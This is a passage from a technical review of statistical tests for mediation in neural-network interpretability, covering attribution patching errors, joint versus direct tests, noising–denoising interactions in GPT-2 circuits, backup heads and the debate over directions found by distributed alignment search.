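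Estimating the curvature term takes one extra backward pass. Adding the term moved the head up to 12th place and reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the remaining combination, the activation changes were so large that the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the change into five steps and correcting each one brought the error down to 18%. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the curvature term by the linear estimate to get a warning score. In one model, flagging components with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

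Averaging over more prompts reduces the noise from variation between prompts, but it does not remove the errors in attribution patching estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows that a component's error tends to have the same sign across prompts of the same task. With more prompts, the standard error therefore shrinks around the wrong value, and a direct test on the estimates can give a very small p-value for an effect that exact patching would not find.

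The same regularity makes the error easy to correct. Zhang and colleagues patch a few prompts exactly, compute each component's average error on them, and add it to the average estimate from all the other prompts. For attention heads in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% on a task of completing factual statements. Using only the exact measurements from the patched prompts was 6 to 15 times worse.

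This suggests a direct test that needs few patching runs. If the patched prompts are a random sample, separate from the screened ones, the variance of the corrected average is the variance of the estimates divided by the number of screened prompts, plus the variance of the errors divided by the number of patched prompts. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have one of 0.2, then 5,000 screened prompts and 50 patched ones give a standard error of √(1/5,000 + 0.04/50), or about 0.03. The 50 patched prompts alone would give about 0.14.

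### The average of products and the product of averages

When effects differ between prompts, the average indirect effect in a linear model is

E[a_i·b_i] = E[a_i]·E[b_i] + Cov(a_i, b_i)

where E means the average over prompts. The covariance is positive if the prompts with a large a_i tend also to have a large b_i, and negative if they tend to have a small one. The direct test concerns the left side of the equation. A two-part test based on average effects concerns only the first term on the right.

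*The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects* (Glynn, 2012) uses this identity to criticise political scientists' habit of showing that A affects B and that B affects C, then concluding that A affects C through B. The conclusion can be wrong even if both average effects are estimated without bias. One of Glynn's examples is a claim that countries with an Islamic religious tradition tend to be less democratic partly because of the subordination of women, with the ratio of men to women as the mediator. Splitting the countries by income barely changed the impression given by the two average effects but substantially changed the estimated indirect effect.

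Psychologists had already found the same term in studies that follow people over time. In an example from Kenny, Korchmaros and Bolger's *Lower Level Mediation in Multilevel Models*, daily stress affects how a person copes, coping affects mood, and the strength of both links varies from person to person. The formula for the average indirect effect must then include the covariance between the two strengths.

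Glynn stresses that regressions cannot estimate this covariance, because they give average effects and the covariance depends on the effects within each individual. Randomising the treatment does not help. In a network, however, a researcher can measure a_i and b_i on the same prompt and calculate the covariance. If two separate studies each report one of the average effects, the reader cannot calculate it, even if both studies are flawless.

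### Three cases with 400 prompts

The following constructed cases show how badly the covariance can mislead. In each, a researcher knows a_i and b_i exactly for 400 prompts. The joint test uses the averages of a_i and b_i, and the direct test uses the average of a_i·b_i.

Suppose first that in 200 prompts the head responds to the pronoun but the output does not depend on the head (a = 1, b = 0), while in the other 200 the output depends on the head but the head does not respond to the pronoun (a = 0, b = 1). Both averages are 0.5, with a standard error of 0.025, so T_a and T_b are both about 20 and the joint test rejects. Yet the indirect effect is zero in every prompt, so the covariance of −0.25 exactly cancels the product of the averages. A larger sample would only strengthen the rejection. The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis that at least one average is zero, but that hypothesis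 is no longer equivalent to the absence of mediation.

The opposite mistake occurs if a = b = 1 in half of the prompts and a = b = −1 in the other half. Both averages are zero, so the joint test detects no mediation, yet the indirect effect is 1 in every prompt. A neuron could plausibly behave like this if it is active when the pronoun refers to the first person in the sentence. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changing *he* to *she* activates the neuron, and its activation favours "was caring". If the farmer comes first and the nurse second, the same change switches the neuron off, and its activation now favours "was screaming", assuming that this continuation fits the farmer in both sentences. The neuron mediates the stereotyped response in both word orders, but its average a and b are both zero in a dataset with equal numbers of each order.

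In the third case, a_i and b_i are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. T_a and T_b then each have an expected value of 0.2 × √400 = 4. Each separate test has 98% power, and the joint test has 0.98², or 96%. The average indirect effect is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while the products have a standard deviation of 1.04. The direct test statistic has an expected value of 0.04/0.052 = 0.77, so the test has 12% power. To match the joint test, the direct test would need about 9,200 prompts.

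| Prompts | Average a and b | Covariance | Average indirect effect | Joint test rejects | Direct test rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half with a = 1, b = 0; half with a = 0, b = 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | always | never |
| Half with a = b = 1; half with a = b = −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | never | always |
| a and b independent | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 96% | 12% |

(When every product is the same, as in the first two rows, the standard error is zero and there is no need for a test. The entries show what would happen with a little variation around those values in the second row and none in the first.)

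The two-part test's advantage in the last row comes entirely from the assumption that the covariance is zero. If the correlation between a_i and b_i were −0.04, the average indirect effect would be zero, but the joint test would still reject about 96% of the time. With 400 prompts, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.05, so the researcher couldn't tell −0.04 from zero. Checking the assumption well enough to rely on it takes about as many prompts as the direct test needs.

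A two-part test on patching data is therefore worth using only if there is some other reason to believe the two effects are unrelated across prompts. Such a reason is hard to think of for a network, because the same words influence both the component and everything downstream of it.

### When the average itself misleads

The direct test can also miss a mediator whose effects cancel across prompts. Suppose that changing the pronoun raises a neuron's activation in half of the prompts and lowers it in the other half, and that the output always rises with the neuron's activation. If the indirect effect is 1 in half of the prompts and −1 in the rest, its average is zero, and both the direct test and the joint test miss the neuron even though it mediates in every prompt.

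*On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (2022) describes the same problem in people. If a treatment raises the mediator for some and lowers it for others, the average indirect effect is a weighted difference between the effects in the two groups, so it can be zero even though everyone is affected. Assuming that the treatment moves the mediator in the same direction for everyone avoids the problem. This has to be assumed for patients, but in a network the researcher can check it by looking at the sign of a_i on each prompt.

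Kramár and colleagues found that positive and negative effects often cancel across prompts in the indirect object task. Their cancellation ratio is calculated by dividing the absolute value of the summed effects by the sum of their absolute values, then subtracting the result from one. It is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For the independent effects in the table above, the average absolute effect is 0.66 and the average effect is 0.04, so the ratio is 0.94. The component matters on most prompts, but it pushes the output up almost as often as down. Whether it "mediates the behaviour" depends on whether "the behaviour" means a consistent tendency or the model's responses to individual prompts.

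For screening, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates so that positive and negative effects on different prompts don't cancel out. But this average is a poor basis for a test against zero, because it is positive for any component that has an effect on even one prompt. A better summary is the share of prompts on which the indirect effect exceeds some minimum size. If 100 of 400 randomly chosen prompts meet this threshold, the share is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 29%. This share also works for components that respond only to one particular name. Kramár and colleagues saw a few of these, and a plain average would make them look unimportant.

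### Why zero is a poor null hypothesis

Some effects in a network are exactly zero, and we can identify them without data. In GPT-2, a word's activations depend only on that word and the ones before it. The two prompts are identical up to the pronoun, so their activations are the same at every earlier word, and *a* is zero there. For a last-layer neuron at any word but the final one, *b* is zero because the neuron cannot affect the prediction of the next word.

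Almost everywhere else, an average effect of exactly zero would be a coincidence. Suppose a component has an average indirect effect of 0.004, about a thousandth of the total effect of 3.0 in the pronoun example, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 400 prompts, the test statistic has an expected value of 0.4, and the component will probably look inactive. With 40,000 prompts and the same network, the expected value is 4, and the effect will almost certainly be statistically significant.

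### Testing against a minimum effect

The remedy is to make the smallest effect that matters, θ, the boundary of the null hypothesis. If the researcher expects the component to promote the behaviour, the null hypothesis is that the average indirect effect is at most θ, and the test statistic is

(average D_i − θ) / standard error

At the 5% level, the test rejects if this is above 1.645. (The cutoff is lower than 1.96 because only large positive effects count.)

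In the invented experiment on head 10 in layer 5, the average noising effect was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04. A researcher who requires at least 5% of the total effect would set θ = 0.15. The statistic is then (0.20 − 0.15)/0.04 = 1.25, which gives a p-value of 0.11. The same data gave a statistic of 5 when tested against zero, so there is strong evidence that the head has some effect, but the experiment does not establish that the effect reaches 5% of the total. If the true average is 0.20, the researcher would need about 1,600 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.15.

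The minimum can also be a share of the behaviour that patching restores. Asiaee divides the denoising effect by the total effect for each prompt pair and limits the result to between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the patch restores nothing and 1 means that it restores the clean behaviour completely. The researcher then claims only that the average exceeds a stated minimum. Because the scores have fixed limits, a simple formula due to Wassily Hoeffding gives an interval without assuming a normal distribution. With 400 prompts it extends 0.068 either side of the average at 95% confidence, so an average of 0.30 supports a claim of at least 0.23. (Asiaee's confidence sequences extend this to researchers who check the results as they come in.)

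Setting negative scores to zero can inflate a component's average. A component that restores 30% of the behaviour on half of the prompts and reverses it by 30% on the others averages zero before this change and 0.15 after it. It would exceed a minimum of 0.10 even though it restores none of the behaviour on average. Anyone using this score should check how often the original value is negative.

A researcher may instead want to show that a component does not matter. Failing to reject the hypothesis of zero effect is weak evidence for this, because there can be too few prompts to detect an effect. Kramár and colleagues reverse the hypotheses for the components that their screen did not select. Their null hypothesis is that at least one of these components has an effect of θ or more, and rejecting it lets them conclude that the screen missed no component with an effect that large.

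Researchers can test whether a screen has missed any component with an effect of at least θ by patching random sets of components instead of patching each one separately. For each component, they compare the average effect of sets that include it with that of sets that don't, and calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that its effect is at least θ. The overall p-value is the largest of these, as in the joint significance test. Repeating the calculation with different values of θ gives an upper bound on the largest effect the screen could have missed. This bound depends on the effects of components in a set being roughly additive.

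With enough prompts, a minimum effect also removes the mathematical difficulty that two-part tests have at the origin. On the graph of a against b, the components with |ab| ≤ θ fill a region around both axes, whose edge consists of four smooth curves that never meet. The origin is well inside this region. It is desirable for a test to almost never reject there, because components near the origin have effects too small to matter.

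At the edge, the straight-line approximation behind the Sobel test works reasonably well. The terms it keeps, b·e_a and a·e_b, cannot both vanish, because a and b are both nonzero. With θ = 0.15 and a standard error of 0.05 for each estimate, the typical size of the term it drops is at most 9% of the typical size of the terms it keeps.

The two-part test still omits the covariance between the links. In the case where half of the prompts have only the first link and half have only the second, the product of the averages is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.018 by Sobel's formula. Testing this product against a minimum of 0.15 gives a statistic of 5.7, which would indicate a substantial indirect effect, although patching would give zero on all 400 prompts.

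## Intervention experiments: when components interact

Noising and denoising can give opposite results for the same component. Head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small belongs to the circuit for identifying indirect objects, a group of heads that leads the model to continue "Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica" when the sentence has already named both. The score is the model's preference for the right name over the repeated one, measured as a difference in logits (the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities). Over 1,000 prompt pairs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this head has an average indirect effect of +1.085 by denoising and −0.473 by noising, both more than 30 standard errors from zero. A researcher using a direct test would therefore conclude with near certainty that the head helps if they used denoising, or that it harms if they used noising.

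### Every component has a bypass

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that keeps a running total for each word, in the form of a list of numbers. Researchers call this total the residual stream. Every attention head and feed-forward layer takes it as input and adds its own output to it. The outputs of earlier layers stay in the total, so they reach later layers without passing through a given head, as do the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Together these outputs form the head's bypass, which doesn't change when the head's own output is overwritten.

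Later layers receive only the sum of the two. Let m be the head's output on the clean prompt and r the bypass, let m′ and r′ be their values on the corrupted prompt, and let f be the computation that turns the sum into a score. Then

Noising = f(r + m) − f(r + m′)

Denoising = f(r′ + m) − f(r′ + m′)

The interaction is the first line minus the second, so noising equals denoising plus the interaction. If f is linear, the bypass cancels within each line and the interaction is zero. If f squares its input and all the quantities are single numbers, multiplying out gives

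Interaction = 2(m − m′)(r − r′)

The general formula has the same ingredients: the change in the head's output, the change in the bypass, and the curvature of f (2 for a square). Both measurements move the head's output from m′ to m and add up the slope of the score along the way. They differ only if moving the bypass from r′ to r changes that slope, and curvature measures how much it does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is exactly the product of the two changes and the average curvature between the four runs. It follows that

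|interaction| ≤ (size of the head's change) × (size of the bypass's change) × (greatest curvature)

Suppose a different corrupted prompt is closer to the clean one, so that both changes are half as large. The bound falls to a quarter, while the indirect effects fall to roughly half, so the interaction matters less relative to those effects. The researchers also moved the outputs of six heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts when the average curvature stays about the same.

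### How much the rankings differ

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head both ways on several tasks and, for each way, ranked the heads by average effect. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings in GPT-2 small. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated. In the year task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32.

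| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | *he* replaces *she* | 0.603 |
| Later year | 01 replaces the last two digits of the first year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three different new names | 0.509 |

The correlations for the last two rows are even lower in larger models, at 0.15 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

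The researchers attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. The amount of interaction depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later layers are in between. The number of changed words is a poor guide, because the agreement and gender tasks both change a single word. The two indirect object rows concern the same network and behaviour, so the amount of interaction also depends partly on which corrupted prompt the researcher chooses.

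Rank correlation gives all 144 heads equal weight, and heads with tiny effects easily swap ranks, so the correlation can be low even when the two measurements agree about the important heads. This may be why the correlation for the gender task is only 0.603, even though Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect.

### Large disagreements about important heads

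On the indirect object task, the measurements do disagree about the heads that matter. Wang and colleagues had earlier mapped the circuit for this task by hand and sorted its 26 heads by function. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads detect that a name occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the other name to the output. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely.

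The next table gives average effects for some of these heads when the corrupted prompt has three different names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the numbers in brackets are ranks among all 144 heads.

| Head | Function | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
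| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Restoring L9H9's clean output in a corrupted run (denoising) has a larger effect than restoring any other head's, but corrupting L9H9 in a clean run reduces the model's performance only slightly. Heads that detect repeated names have a large effect when corrupted but almost none when restored. Restoring one detector does so little because the other heads are still processing the corrupted prompt, in which no name occurs twice.

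Neither the noising ranking nor the denoising ranking recovers the circuit. The top 26 heads under noising include all nine detectors, while the top 26 under denoising include only one, L5H5. But the four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising and between 15 and 128 under noising.

Using more similar prompts makes the rankings agree but doesn't solve this problem. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, a name still occurs twice, and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising any longer. The interaction is small partly because the comparison no longer involves detecting repetition. A researcher who chose this corruption to satisfy a test's assumptions would miss some of the heads the test was supposed to find.

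### One null hypothesis for each kind of prompt

Adding the interaction term dXM to the regression gives two null hypotheses, ab = 0 on corrupted prompts (denoising) and a(b + d) = 0 on clean ones (noising). Both are true if a = 0, but otherwise one can be true and the other false.

L4H11 comes close to this. If we choose units in which the prompt changes its activation by 1, then b is 0.001 and b + d is 0.451. The direct test finds no effect by denoising, where the 95% interval is 0.001 ± 0.003, but the noising effect is about 38 standard errors from zero. (This is also the head that attribution patching ranks far too low.)

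A regression without the interaction term estimates a weighted average of the two slopes. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts and the same spread of activations in each group, its estimate of b approaches the midpoint of b and b + d. If the slopes for L9H6 matched the patching results, the midpoint would be 0.31, which would look like a modest helpful effect on all prompts. If the slopes were 1 and −1, the midpoint would be zero, and more data would not reveal the effect.

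Including the interaction term reduces power. Each slope now depends on only half of the prompts, so its standard error is about √2 times as large. For a link with an expected test statistic of 3 in the full data, the statistic falls to 2.1 and the power of its separate test falls from 85% to 56%.

A researcher who wants to claim mediation on at least one kind of prompt has to split the 5% level between the two tests. Claiming it on both kinds requires all three quantities (a, b and b + d) to be nonzero, so a joint significance test needs three significant results. If all three quantities are zero and the estimates are independent, the test gives a false positive with probability 0.05³, or once in 8,000 tests, compared with once in 400 for the ordinary joint test. The direct tests of noising and denoising avoid this conservatism.

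### Backup heads look inactive

Suppose that heads P and Q each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the score is the larger of the two numbers. Corrupting either head alone leaves the score at 1, because the other still writes 1. Corrupting both lowers it to 0. Each head therefore has an effect of 0 under noising, even though the pair accounts for the entire behaviour. Under denoising, each has an effect of 1, because restoring either one raises the score from 0 to 1.

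A two-part test on clean prompts would show that Q has a nonzero a but no effect on the output. That result would be correct, and more prompts would only confirm it. Concluding that Q has no role would be a mistake, though, because Q does affect the output once P is removed.

Real networks behave somewhat like this. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation for many individual heads in the later layers of models including Pythia-1B. Removing one of these heads usually still lowers the score, but by less than the head's direct contribution.

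Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads in GPT-2 small by ablating the three name movers and looking for heads with a noticeable direct effect afterwards. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well two scores pick out these eight among the 141 heads that are not name movers. The first score, the effect of ablating a head in the intact model, ranks a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time (chance is 50%). This rises to 94% with the second score, which measures how much the head's effect grows after the name movers are ablated.

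But the backup heads do not all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's noising effect before and after ablating the name movers. The effect of L10H2 rose from +0.05 to +0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). The effects of L10H6 and L11H9 rose by 0.10 and 0.07. However, the effects of three heads that Wang and colleagues had described as resembling name movers changed by at most 0.02. Their negative interaction had suggested that they were substitutes for the name movers, but the joint ablation does not support this. These results may still fit with the 94%, because a small increase can rank highly if most other heads do not change.

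*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that the network repairs itself. It argues that some heads already oppose others in the intact model, and that ablating a head also removes what the opposing heads respond to, so their opposition weakens and the loss looks smaller than it should. Negative name mover L10H7 fits this account. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its noising effect changes from −1.25 to +0.27 when the name movers are removed. Whichever explanation is right, a head's effect in the intact model is a poor guide to its effect after other heads have been removed.

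To find such heads, a researcher has to test a null hypothesis about the damaged network, for example that a head has no effect once the name movers are ablated. The test is no harder, but the researcher has to know which heads to ablate, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Wang and colleagues could choose the right three because they had already worked out what the name movers did.

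### Single effects do not add up

When a researcher ablates two components together, the effect is the sum of their separate noising effects plus a cross-interaction, which is the change in one component's effect when the other is already ablated. Ablating feed-forward layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the score on the year task by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The layers' functions partly overlap, so ablating either one lowers the score more when the other is already ablated.

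The opposite happens when one component depends on another. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a repetition-detecting head, the cross-interaction is negative, because each head has less effect without the other. The S-inhibition heads have a positive cross-interaction with both negative name movers, whose harmful effects shrink when an S-inhibition head is missing. But when measured one at a time, the repetition-detecting heads and the negative name movers all have a positive interaction with the rest of the network. That number alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a head that provides input to the S-inhibition heads from one that works against the answer they help to produce.

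With more than two components, each group of two or more has its own interaction term, so the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million terms. The heads' individual published effects add up to 5.66 when measured by noising and 3.51 by denoising, while corrupting all 26 heads at once lowers the score by 4.75.

Corrupting all 144 heads lowers the score by 3.68, less than corrupting the 26 circuit heads alone. The drop is also smaller in 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs. The difference comes from the other 118 heads. Corrupting them lowers the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted. These heads therefore raise the score when the circuit works, but push the model towards the wrong name when it does not.

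A subset of heads can therefore have a larger effect than all the heads together. Vig and colleagues found that intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144, but this is weak evidence that the other 134 do nothing. Significant results for 10 separate heads also do not establish the size of their combined effect. To test the combined effect, a researcher can patch the 10 heads as a group on each prompt pair and apply the direct test to the group's effect.

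### Where interaction is small

The subject–verb results show that interaction can be negligible in a real language model. It is also negligible in many of the networks researchers use to check their methods. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what each component does and can check whether a method for finding circuits gives the right answer.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

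The compiler makes it likely that a component has the same effect on clean and corrupted inputs. It stores each variable of the program in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if a later operation combines the patched component's output with something else that differs between the two inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Trained networks are not bound by these rules, so a test that assumes equal effects could do well on most of these compiled programs and still fail on GPT-2.

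Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, report no interaction in another kind of network. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses its input into a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. Roy and colleagues trained 75 such networks on four tabular datasets and one image dataset. For each group of input features, they measured how far changing the features moved the compressed numbers, then repeated this with one encoder layer frozen at its original activations. The mediation ratio is the share of the effect that freezing the layer removes. Their measure of "nonlinear interaction strength" is the fraction of ratios outside 0 to 1, and it was zero for every model.

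This measure would miss most interactions. For example, if the total effect is 3, noising gives 2.5 and denoising gives 0.5, the ratios are 0.83 and 0.17. Both are within the range even though the interaction is 2. The ratio also cannot exceed 1, because the researchers measure both effects as distances, which are never negative, so it leaves the range only if freezing a layer makes the effect larger.

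The encoders also have no bypass. Each layer receives information only from the layer before it, so freezing one layer blocks the whole effect and gives a ratio of 1, however nonlinear the later layers are. In the notation above, r and r′ are both absent, so noising and denoising must agree. Roy, Misra and colleagues recognise that the high ratios result from this structure and recommend studying networks with skip connections, which let information pass around a layer. They have some separate evidence that the encoders are nearly linear, because the compressed numbers moved almost in proportion to the size of the input change. But results from these encoders are weak evidence about transformers, where every component has a bypass.

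### Measuring the interaction

A researcher who has run both noising and denoising already has the interaction for each prompt pair and can use a one-sample t-test to check whether its average differs from zero. For L9H9, the 95% confidence interval for this average is −2.35 to −2.22. *Everything all at once* (2025) proposes a similar test for environmental health, where people are exposed to several substances at once. The test estimates the average outcome under each of four combinations of exposures, combines these averages with the same plus and minus signs, and rejects the hypothesis of no interaction if the confidence interval excludes zero.

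Like indirect effects, interactions can be positive on some prompts and negative on others and average to zero, so the values for individual prompts are worth examining too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against trying to remove the interaction from the results, because its sign and size are clues to what a component does. Reporting the noising effect, the denoising effect and their difference preserves this information.

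### Sharing the effect between components

Sometimes a researcher needs a single number for each component, and these numbers should add up to the total change in the score. One way to get them is to change the components from corrupted to clean one at a time and record how much each change moves the score. The results depend on the order, so the researcher averages each component's result over all possible orders. This average is the component's Shapley value.

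For heads P and Q, where the score is the larger of the two outputs, whichever head changes first gets an effect of 1 and the other gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each head gets 0.5, and the two add up to the total of 1. For one component and its bypass, the Shapley value is the midpoint of denoising and noising, which is 1.43 for L9H9 and 0.31 for L9H6. The value for L9H6 is a fair share in this sense, but it does not show that the head's effect changes sign.

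*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) averages over orders in this way to estimate interventional indirect effects. Ordinary patching replaces an activation with the one that the same input would produce under the other condition. For interventional effects, the researcher instead draws the replacement from similar inputs that meet that condition. Statisticians developed these effects for data with several mediators whose order they did not know. Their decomposition of the total effect has a further term that includes the interactions between mediators.

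Rountree and colleagues' network passes all information through a layer of labelled concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft controller.

The layer has no bypass, and the training procedure penalises concepts whose separate contributions do not add up to the total. In the aircraft task, the concepts that applied to a situation accounted for 94.5% of the measured effect, compared with 88.1% without the extra penalties and 50.0% in an earlier network of the same kind. In a car-racing task, the penalties made little difference (89.8% with them, 87.5% without), so most of the improvement there came from the architecture. This approach reduces interaction by building and training a new component, so it does not help explain an existing model such as GPT-2.

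### Tests that allow curved relations

Some mediation tests do not assume linear relationships. Tan, Li and Xue (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Nonlinear Mediation Analysis of Random Objects*, use kernel regression, which fits curves using a measure of similarity between observations. The mediator can be a vector or a probability distribution. They scale the squared length of the estimated indirect effect by its estimated variance and compare the result with a distribution they derive mathematically, so the test needs no bootstrap.

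The test was applied to data from 2,231 US counties to see whether fine-particle air pollution mediates part of the effect of summer heat on age at death. The indirect effect was statistically significant in low-income counties (p = 0.003) but not in high-income ones (p = 0.369).

The method allows each relation to be curved but assumes that the exposure and the mediator contribute separately to the outcome, so their contributions add. In a network, this would cover a head whose influence levels off as its activation grows, but not L9H9, whose influence depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. To cover L9H9, the statistical model would need a term that combines the exposure and the mediator, as dXM does in the linear case.

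Allowing curved relationships does not remove the composite null hypothesis either. The variance that Tan and colleagues use has two parts, like Sobel's, and both vanish when neither link exists. Their simulations include cases with one link missing but none with both missing, so they do not show whether the test is conservative when neither link exists.

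## Constructed counterexamples: vector activations, correlated estimates and uncontrolled prompts

### Two real effects and no mediation

The linear model treats a component's activation as a single number. Suppose instead that it is a pair, (m₁, m₂). Changing *he* to *she* raises m₁ by 1 and leaves m₂ alone, while the output score equals m₂. A probe would find the pronoun in this activation, and steering the activation along m₂ would change the score. With enough prompts, both results could reach any level of statistical significance. But patching the whole activation leaves the score unchanged, because changing the pronoun changes only m₁.

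For a vector activation, a and b are lists of numbers, here (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a linear model, the indirect effect is the sum of the products, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, which is 0 here. "No mediation" can therefore be true in a fourth way, when neither list is zero but the two are at right angles. Long lists are often nearly at right angles. An attention head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at each word, and two random directions in 64 dimensions have a cosine of about 1/8 in absolute value. Unless training has aligned a and b, most of the pronoun's effect on the head is in directions that hardly affect the output.

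Reducing the pair to one number can hide this. One such number is the position along the diagonal, s = (m₁ + m₂)/√2. The pronoun raises s by 0.71, and moving the activation one unit along the diagonal raises the score by 0.71, so the product of the two effects is 0.5. Patching only the diagonal part of the activation adds (0.5, 0.5) to it and raises the score by 0.5. Patching only the part along the other diagonal adds (0.5, −0.5) and lowers the score by 0.5. The two patches add up to the real change, (1, 0), and their effects cancel.

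*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this example to show that part of an activation can have an effect that the whole does not. Both the joint significance test and the direct test would reject the null hypothesis for the diagonal. Regression would also be misleading. If m₁ and m₂ otherwise vary independently and equally between prompts, regressing the score on the pronoun and s gives an indirect effect of 0.5 and a direct effect of −0.5, although the pronoun has no effect on the score.

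A two-part test can target the right quantity, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. The gradient of this sum consists of the entries of b and a, so it is zero only if both vectors are zero. The linear approximation behind the Sobel test therefore works for two nonzero vectors at right angles. Patching the whole component is simpler.

### Directions found by training

A training procedure might arrive at the diagonal, even though nobody would choose it by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching along it makes the network behave as if it had been given the other prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argued that this can create a mediator instead of finding an existing one.

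Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from 5, but only along the diagonal of the first two numbers. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, the same as if we had replaced the third number instead. Replacing both of the first two numbers gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

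They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The feature was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. They trained one direction in the activations of the 3,072 neurons of feed-forward layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last word. The matrix that maps the neurons' activations to the residual stream has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name.

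| What the patch replaces | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

For the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that cannot affect where the three name movers attend. The three patches have roughly the same effect there. Among the neurons, the learned direction has a large effect, but most of it depends on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself. Patching the whole layer slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and templates, so this is not simple overfitting. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

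Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, objected to the word "illusion" and to the test for it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). In the toy network, the third hidden number does carry the signal. But the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, because moving the second number down by 1 and the third up by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves 20% of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would reject the one direction that both sides consider faithful. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that have no effect later in the network, and that a good description of the network may include some of that variation.

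Wu and colleagues also point out that the 47% patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component seldom flips an answer alone, and that three with this effect would do so together. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to change the facts that GPT-2 XL recalls. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues are right that this is little evidence of how the model stores facts in general.

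The objection to removing the disconnected part seems correct, but it does not apply to the comparison with the whole layer, which gives 47% against −8% for the neurons. The layer may contain two real signals about name position that happen to cancel, as Makelov and colleagues say. But they expect such a direction in every feed-forward layer between two communicating components, and it would be odd for signals to cancel in all of them. There is little dispute about the facts of layer 8, since Wu and colleagues' own experiments also found hardly any information about name position in its neurons.

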